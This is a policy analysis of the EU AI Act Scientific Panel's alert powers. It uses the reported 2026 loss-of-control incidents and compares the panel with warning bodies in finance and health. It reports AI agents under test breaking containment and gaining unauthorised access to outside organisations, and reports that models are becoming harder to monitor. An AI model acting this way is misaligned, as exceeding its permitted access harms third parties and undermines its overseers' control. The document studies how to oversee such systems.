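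The Commission can choose members who disagree with one another when it fills the seats again in 2028. It could look for a few respected researchers who doubt that current tests reveal much about real danger, and ask one of them to review each draft alert. An alert that passed that review would be harder to dismiss as the view of a small circle. But officials would choose these skeptics, and officials who wanted fewer alerts could appoint many of them.

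## The panel's first test: the loss-of-control incidents of 2026

The Commission had planned to use qualified alerts well before the summer of 2026, to monitor models in the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026. Less than six weeks later, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

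### From the break-ins to the first questions

The panel could hardly have warned anyone about the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the early signs came from OpenAI's tests, which the panel has no right to see. OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Other AI companies had similar accidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has cited more than 20 loss-of-control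 incidents at leading companies in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission listed loss of control among the systemic risks the rules cover. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Virkkunen later said the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the Office was asking about containment before the panel had any known part in the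 matter.

The panel had held its first regular meeting by early August. Its first known discussion of the break-ins came at a special meeting on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure, though members may have discussed them by email over the summer. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published its brief on the case by the time of that meeting.

### The special meeting and what followed

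Virkkunen opened the meeting on 9 October. It covered the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission. The Office asked the companies to report all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result.

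Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This subject was on the agenda of the 9 October meeting, which is some evidence that the meeting influenced the questions, though the AI Office could have chosen the subject both times. Recursive self-improvement does not appear in any published summary of the questions.

It is unclear when the panel's questions reached the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the morning of 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. If the requests behind that report included the panel's questions, the panel had a weekend and two working days to write them. That is possible, but the newsletter in which Uuk describes a request for additional information came out on 24 November, so the questions may have gone out in a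 later round.

In mid-November, the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum and the AI Board on recent incidents, and the panel's chair spoke to both bodies. On 23 November, the panel met in person for the first time. The Office reported on its enforcement work, and the members discussed the scope of their first projects, including one on loss of control.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

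### No alert on the public record

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert about these incidents or any other risk. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings do not mention one, nor does its account of the AI Board's 18 November meeting (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026) or the news coverage of the two cases.

The panel could still have sent an alert in confidence, since the Commission has no clear duty to publish alerts. The spokesperson's statement doesn't settle whether it did, because the statement is about the measures the Commission has taken, and those that can follow an alert include a request for information.

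### Does the Act reach a test that goes wrong?

The break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, development and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argued in October that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, according to Constantin.

According to Faisal, Commission officials look at the effects instead, and think the exclusion no longer protects a company once its agents have an impact outside the laboratory, for example on Hugging Face's users in the EU.

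This fits the exclusion's purpose better than its wording. Lawmakers presumably wanted to leave research alone because it usually affects nobody else. But Article 2(8) excludes an activity regardless of how it turns out. If a chemistry laboratory is exempt from product rules, an explosion does not turn its experiment into a product, although other laws apply to the damage. Article 2(8) does keep testing "in real world conditions" within the Act, but that phrase seems to be meant for planned trials, and these agents were supposed to be working in isolation.

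People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is probably stronger, because it does not require the test itself to fall under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic already have advanced models on the market, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from their "development" as well as their sale and use. The Commission could ask whether a company had taken the possibility of an escape seriously, without having to prove that the escape itself was a breach. A company could reply that Article 55 covers development only for models that it has released or is about to release, and that an internal test model is neither.

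The Commission's position would be easiest to defend for a model that was already on sale at the time of the test, since the exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on sale. Faisal names two of the Anthropic models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and describes only the third as unreleased. The release dates may therefore matter as much as the legal theory.

The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, so OpenAI's lawyers would presumably argue that the company cannot be fined for what happened in July. The Commission could answer that a company whose risk assessment was still inadequate in August was breaking the rules then.

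The dispute affects the panel as well as the companies. On a literal reading of the Act, the panel could not have issued a valid alert about an unreleased test model, however dangerous it was. Members could instead test the company's released models for the same behaviour and write the alert about one of those. But that works only if a released model behaves similarly, and the unreleased one may well be more capable.

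Some members of the European Parliament think the incidents have exposed a gap in the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss are among those concerned that the law does not fully protect people and European businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive. Virkkunen considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents, but that position will be hard to defend if a court decides that the Act doesn't apply to agents during testing.

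### Quick advice or an unused power?

If the panel has sent no alert, one explanation is that it didn't need to. The AI Office already knew about the break-ins, because the companies had told it and newspapers had covered them for weeks. Members could pass a question to the Office without collecting 31 votes or settling whether a test model counts as a model under the Act. They could also ask both companies the same questions and raise the general problem of monitoring. An alert concerns a single model, so covering both companies would have taken at least two.

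Whether this was faster depends on the starting date. If the members had had an alert ready to send on 9 October, with a week for voting and two weeks for the AI Office, the Office would have had to decide by 30 October. Informal advice was more than two weeks faster than that if the panel's questions went out by 14 October, but about two weeks slower if they went out in mid-November.

The informal route looks much worse when the count starts in July. In the invented example of January 2027, members sent an alert 22 days after their first suspicion. At that pace, members who started on 22 July would have sent one on 13 August, and the Office would have had to decide by 27 August. Even with the 20-day delay in that example, the deadline would have been 16 September, about three weeks before the panel's special meeting. This timeline is optimistic because the members had only just been appointed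 and would have had to find 31 votes during the August holidays. Still, it suggests that the formal procedure did not make the panel slow.

The less comfortable explanation is that the AI Office set the agenda and the panel helped with it. The Office chose the first questions in August and presented its priorities to the panel in November. It also decides what to do with the replies, which the panel may have no right to read. Members who contribute questions to the Office's investigation are not making an independent judgement that the Office must answer. An alert would have given the Office few new facts, but it would have forced a decision within two weeks and recorded that most of the panel thought one was necessary.

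One appointment shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The AI Office has made Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's list of panel members also includes an Alessandro Abate, presumably the same person. Somebody in both roles can quickly pass a colleague's concern to the right official, which is how informal advice is supposed to work. But he would also vote on alerts addressed to the office he advises. He would have only one of 60 votes, so it matters more whether other members come to treat talking to him as a substitute for an alert.

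The public record fits both explanations. The following evidence would help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Informal advice worked | The panel's power went unused |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the 9 October meeting | Members asked for it | Officials called it and chose the subjects |
| The questions members proposed | The AI Office sent nearly all of them | The Office dropped the awkward ones |
| Discussion of an alert | Members considered one and judged it unnecessary | Officials discouraged one, or nobody raised it |
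| The companies' replies | Members read them and advise on the next step | Only officials read them |

The Commission could clear up most of this by publishing the minutes of the meetings with the companies' secrets removed. Once the investigation is over, it could also publish the panel's proposed questions, which would reveal much less about a company than its answers would.

The Commission's decision on whether to open formal proceedings may be more informative than any document. If it opens them, the panel's members can reasonably think their advice has worked. If it closes the matter and some members still see a serious danger, they will have to choose between accepting the decision and starting an alert against the wishes of the officials they work with. There is no public sign so far that they have faced this choice.

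Some scientists seem to have gone further than answering the Office's questions. Jahangir said in October that scientific advisers were calling for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use, but did not name the advisers. If they were panel members acting on their own initiative, that would be evidence that the panel does more than follow the Office's agenda.

### Is the AI Office keeping up?

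Criticism of the EU's response began before the Commission had enforcement powers. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the first known autonomous intrusion with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press. A Commission official said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Voss later criticised the Commission for weak enforcement, including against companies that do too little to avoid losing control of their models.

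The EU replies that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These statements answer people who want a new law better than they answer Voss, who wants the Commission to use the existing one.

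The Commission can partly defend its pace. It sent its first requests in August, 22 days after gaining the power to do so, which is quick by EU standards. But by early December, four months after its powers began, it had announced no model evaluation or formal proceedings. That would be unremarkable in EU competition cases, which often take years, though at the faster end of the UN panel's estimate, four months is long enough for the complexity of the tasks AI models can handle to double.

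The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, which is small but might be enough for these two cases. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so equally thorough assessments of both companies would take 56, or about a week and a half of the whole unit's time. An actual investigation would take much longer, because METR was answering one narrow question with the company's cooperation, and a company that expects a fine will answer through its lawyers. If Virkkunen's figure of more than 20 incidents is right, examining each one as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic would take at least 560 person-weeks, or nearly four months of the whole unit's time.

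Virkkunen expects more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. She says they are often international, so the Commission is also pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. That approach makes sense for companies based in California, but it will not reduce the evaluation unit's workload soon.

### The open letter and checking what companies report

In November, three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers where needed, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and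 argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

The signatories write that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They may be right, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had affected the EU, and it has not published their answers.

That uncertainty supports the letter's most practical demand, which is that the EU be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used or how a model performed in tests. The Act's strictest duties rest largely on these declarations. When the Commission asks a company for every instance in which a model breached containment, it relies on the company to have looked carefully and reported everything it found. A misleading answer can lead to a fine only if someone discovers that it is misleading.

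Spot checks would probably miss incidents this rare. Anthropic found three in 141,006 test runs. If officials had picked 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the three. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to check around 89,000. To verify the findings, the Commission would therefore have to search the full set of logs with its own software, looking, for example, for runs in which a model contacted a computer outside the test. It would also have to confirm that the company had logged every run.

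## How warning bodies in finance and health issue alerts

There is no public record of a qualified alert to learn from, and the IPCC does not issue alerts. But the European Systemic Risk Board, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency have all had to warn of dangers before the evidence was complete. Some of their warnings came too late, and others frightened people more than the danger justified.

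### Central bankers who warn one another

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 financial crisis to look for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) gives the ESRB's General Board up to 37 voting members. Most are central bank governors, and only three come from the ESRB's scientific committee. The members work mainly from statistics and from data that supervisors collect from banks and insurers.

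A third of the voting members can call an extraordinary meeting. Normally two-thirds of the members must take part, and a warning needs a majority of those present, so 13 votes out of 37 can be enough. Under the same rule, the Scientific Panel could issue an alert with the support of 21 members if 40 took part. It now needs 31.

Making a warning public requires two-thirds of the votes cast, as does adopting a recommendation, which proposes a remedy and sets a deadline. Confidential warnings still go to the European Parliament, the Council (where national ministers meet) and the Commission, so the recipient cannot suppress one unnoticed.

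Authorities that receive a recommendation from the ESRB must report what they have done about it and justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it tells the Parliament and the Council. This duty to "act or explain" applies only to recommendations, so a recipient can legally ignore a warning.

The ESRB issued its first general warning since 2010 in *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022* (2022). It called on the financial sector to preserve or strengthen its resilience, according to *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022), a notice from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. Several countries then raised the capital buffers that banks must hold, and no large EU bank failed when Credit Suisse and several American banks got into trouble in March 2023. But some of those countries had announced the increases before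 the warning, so it is hard to give the ESRB much of the credit.

Austria is a better test. In November 2016, the ESRB warned it about risky home loans, and the Austrian authorities responded with non-binding guidance for banks. In February 2022, the ESRB published a formal recommendation, which required Austria to act or explain why it had not, and Austria introduced binding limits that August. The recommendation was not the only cause, because house prices had risen quickly in the meantime and Austrian officials could see that banks were not following the guidance. Still, the recommendation achieved more in less than six months than the warning had in more than five years.

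### A yes-or-no alarm at the World Health Organization

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". An emergency committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who chooses its members, calls its meetings and "makes the final decision" (WHO, 2020). Much of the evidence comes from the affected countries, which must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might qualify. These countries have a reason to play down the event, because a declaration can lead to travel bans and lost trade. AI providers similarly hold much of the evidence about their own models and have a reason to play down the risks.

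After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations. Governments do not have to follow them or explain why they have not. But a government that goes further than WHO advises and significantly restricts travel or trade must give WHO its reasons.

WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. By late June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was saying the epidemic was out of control. WHO's emergency committee first met on 6 August, and the Director-General declared an emergency two days later, 138 days after the first report. By then, countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths, and the epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000 people. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials worried in June about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. An independent review in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable.

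Nobody knows how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, but the case shows the danger of letting an official decide when the experts may meet to consider an alarm. The Scientific Panel is better protected against this because its members can start work on an alert without anyone's permission.

The committee on the new coronavirus met much sooner, but on 22 January 2020 its members had "divergent views", according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). They agreed that the situation was urgent but advised against declaring an emergency. They met again the next day, after China announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and still did not recommend a declaration. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, on the committee's advice. By then, confirmed cases in China had risen from 557 to 7,711,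 according to WHO (2020), though some of that increase probably came from more testing.

The declaration was delayed by a week because the committee could only answer yes or no, and several members thought it was too early to say yes. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The procedure itself did not cause the delay, since the first two sessions took less than eight hours in total. The lost week may have mattered less than it appears from the case numbers, because many governments did little for weeks after the declaration.

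In June 2024, countries agreed to add a new warning level, the "pandemic emergency", according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The new level, which took effect in September 2025, is above the existing one, so it would not have helped a committee that wanted to issue a warning weaker than "emergency".

WHO's committees keep working after an alert. In November 2026, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after a committee meeting. After the Scientific Panel issues an alert, no rule requires it to check again whether the danger has grown or passed.

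### How a suspicion about a medicine becomes a recommendation

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a safety committee for medicines already on sale, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. Most of its members are experts nominated by national governments. It also has six independent scientists, and representatives of patients and health professionals.

The committee's work starts with a "signal", which is information suggesting that a medicine may have a new side effect, or that a known one has changed. Officials look for signals in a database of suspected side effects. If 1% of the reports about a new medicine mention liver failure, compared with 0.1% for other medicines, somebody should investigate. The difference does not prove that the medicine is the cause, because the patients taking it may already have had liver problems.

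EU law requires companies to report suspected side effects, send regular safety reports and tell regulators about signals they find themselves. The main steps and time limits are:

| Step | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious suspected side effect | Company | 15 days |
| Confirm that a signal needs further analysis | EMA or a national authority | 30 days |
| Set its priority and request more data | Safety committee | At one of its monthly meetings |
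| Assess the data and recommend action | Safety committee | Depends on how serious the risk is |
| Recommend action in an urgent procedure | Safety committee | 60 days, or fewer if necessary |

In the urgent procedure, another EMA committee or a group of national regulators then has 30 days to consider the recommendation. If that body departs from it, it must explain the scientific grounds in detail. A national regulator that cannot wait can suspend the medicine in its own country in the meantime.

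The committee can move quickly despite these limits. On 11 March 2021, Denmark paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots, and other countries soon did the same. On 7 April, 27 days later, the committee concluded that unusual clots with low platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect. It had reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, when about 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine. It also concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

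Drug safety monitoring can detect dangers statistically because millions of people take the same medicine and their doctors report what happens. The Scientific Panel will not have this advantage for years, because reports of serious AI incidents are much rarer and the incidents differ greatly from one another.

### False alarms and missed alarms

False alarms are often hard to identify. In June 2009, WHO declared a swine flu pandemic. The virus spread around the world, but it was milder for most people than governments had feared, and several countries were left with millions of unused vaccine doses. WHO was right about the spread, but many people had also taken "pandemic" as a statement about severity.

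Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. WHO had kept its emergency committee members' names secret to protect them from pressure, which made the accusation harder to answer. The Scientific Panel publishes its members' names and interests, so it would be better able to answer such an accusation if an alert turned out to be wrong.

A correct warning can also do harm. The link between AstraZeneca's vaccine and the clots was real, but people who refused the vaccine because of it remained exposed to a virus that was much more dangerous than the vaccine for most older adults. An alert about an AI model could similarly lead a hospital to switch off a useful tool because of a danger unrelated to hospitals.

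Even a confidential false alarm means several weeks of work for a provider's engineers and lawyers. If the alert leaks, customers may leave before the AI Office has read it. A large company can survive this, but a small one with a single model might not. The provider deserves a quick decision and, if a false suspicion has become public, an equally public correction.

False alarms would also damage the panel's credibility. In a hypothetical example, the panel looks into 100 suspicions a year, of which five are real dangers. The figures below are invented.

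| | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers that lead to an alert | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Harmless models that lead to an alert | 10 of 95 | 2 of 95 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 29% | 60% |

The lenient standard detects one more danger but produces eight more false alarms. If that danger is an attack on water utilities, the lenient standard is probably better, even though most of its alerts would be wrong. But this is true only if officials keep reading the alerts carefully. If 14 alerts a year tired them so much that they overlooked half of the real ones, they would respond to two dangers, fewer than under the strict standard.

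Medicines regulators reduce this problem by publishing suspected risks routinely. After each monthly meeting of its safety committee, EMA publishes the signals discussed, and most attract little attention. By contrast, the ESRB's first general warning in almost 12 years was bound to make news. A first alert from the panel after years of silence would attract far more attention than a tenth, which may discourage members from sending it.

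### Making the AI Office explain inaction

The duty to explain inaction would suit the Scientific Panel better than any other feature of these three systems. The AI Office can currently close an alert without giving reasons. An honest explanation of a page or two would be enough, and it would tell the panel's members whether more tests would help.

The drawback is that officials can give a bland explanation, such as "the available information does not justify measures at this stage". The ESRB's rules let it judge the explanation and report an inadequate one to politicians. The panel would need something similar. The AI Office could send each alert and its response in confidence to the AI Board and to the chairs of the relevant committees in the European Parliament. The ESRB's chair already holds closed-door talks with senior members of the Parliament's economic committee at least twice a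 year, so the EU has some experience with this.

A company might quote a decision to close an alert as proof that its model is safe. The AI Office should therefore state what it did not examine.

### A step below a full alert

The experience of January 2020 is a good argument for graded alerts. Under Article 90, the panel can either send a qualified alert or not, so a member who is worried but unsure has to choose. The ESRB's regulation provides for colour-coded risk levels, but using one colour for both severity and likelihood would repeat the confusion of 2009. An alert should instead separately rate severity, urgency and, as IPCC authors do, confidence.

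The panel could also create an early notice below the level of an alert. The European Commission's regulation sets no majority for ordinary advice, so the rules of procedure could let 15 members issue this notice. It would not start the AI Office's two-week deadline. Because it would count as ordinary advice, the basis for publishing it would be clearer than for a full alert.

A lower level carries its own risk, because it makes it easy to stop short of an alert. Officials could encourage worried members to send a notice and wait. A provider might also object that the notice was a way around the 31-vote rule. An expiry date on each notice would help with the first problem. After 30 days, for example, the panel would have to vote on whether to turn the notice into an alert, renew it or withdraw it. WHO's temporary recommendations also lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends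 them.

### Publishing disagreement

In July 2022, nine members of WHO's committee on mpox, a viral disease, opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The Director-General declared one anyway, and WHO published the arguments on both sides. In EMA's urgent procedure, the safety committee must likewise include any divergent positions, and the reasons for them, in its recommendation.

This would suit the panel well, especially when a vote fails. If only 30 of the 60 members support an alert, it does not go out, and the AI Office may never learn that half the panel suspected a danger. The rules of procedure could require the panel to send the Office the vote count and the main arguments as ordinary advice. The Office can act without an alert, so it could side with the minority, as the Director-General did.

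Publishing names is riskier, because a scientist who expects a company to read how they voted may be more cautious, particularly if that company gives them access to its models. Any account the ESRB publishes of its discussions must not let readers identify individual members. The panel could likewise publish the reasons without the names, once the provider has fixed any weakness they describe.

Companies would probably quote the dissent in court. That drawback is acceptable because judges and officials should know about a serious scientific objection, and an alert that addresses the objection will be more convincing than one that leaves it out.

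### A right to data that officials can delay only once

The panel can ask for company documents, but the AI Office may refuse. The ESRB has more power to get data on an individual bank. It must first explain why the bank matters to the wider financial system and consult the responsible European supervisor, which can send the request back for more justification. Once the ESRB has provided that, the authorities that can legally obtain the data must hand it over. The rules seem to let the supervisor delay a request once but not block it.

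The same rule would suit the Scientific Panel. It would keep the AI Office's check on careless requests but remove the Office's power to refuse requests or keep asking questions. The comparison is imperfect because the ESRB gets data that other public authorities already have, while the panel often wants documents that only the company has. The ESRB also consists mainly of public officials, who are used to handling banks' secrets. If the panel had this right, it would therefore need secure equipment and a limit on how many members could read the most sensitive documents.

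Medicines law takes a simpler approach by requiring the most important data to be sent without a request. If the AI Office sent each serious-incident report it received to a few panel members within 15 days, they could look for patterns across companies.

### Who could make these changes

The panel's rules of procedure need the secretariat's agreement and cannot impose duties on the Commission. The Commission can amend its 2025 regulation with the support of national representatives, but only the Parliament and the Council can change the AI Act.

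| Change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Rate severity, urgency and confidence separately | The panel, in its rules of procedure |
| Create an early notice that expires | The panel, in its rules of procedure |
| Send minority views to the AI Office | The panel, in its rules of procedure |
| Require reasons for closing an alert | The Commission, by amending its regulation |
| Count only the members who vote, with a minimum turnout | The Commission, by amending its regulation |
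| Let the panel vote to publish an alert | The Commission, by amending its regulation |
| Guarantee access to company data | The Parliament and the Council, by amending the AI Act |

The Commission could probably require an explanation of each alert's outcome without amending the Act, because its implementing regulation already sets a similar rule, a deadline for the AI Office to handle alerts. It could not guarantee data access this way, because Article 91(3) allows but does not require the Commission to send a provider the panel's request, and an implementing regulation cannot make that step mandatory.

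Some of this can be done without a rule. The AI Office could share incident reports now and start giving reasons with the first alert it closes. The panel could end every alert with a request for a written explanation by a certain date. The Office could ignore the request, but panel members would have a written record that they had asked.

The panel should settle the voting and dissent rules before it has a particular company in mind. Once members are arguing about a real model, any proposed rule will look like an attempt to help or hurt that model's provider. The regulation requires the panel and the secretariat to review the rules of procedure at least every two years, so a cautious first version would not have to be permanent.
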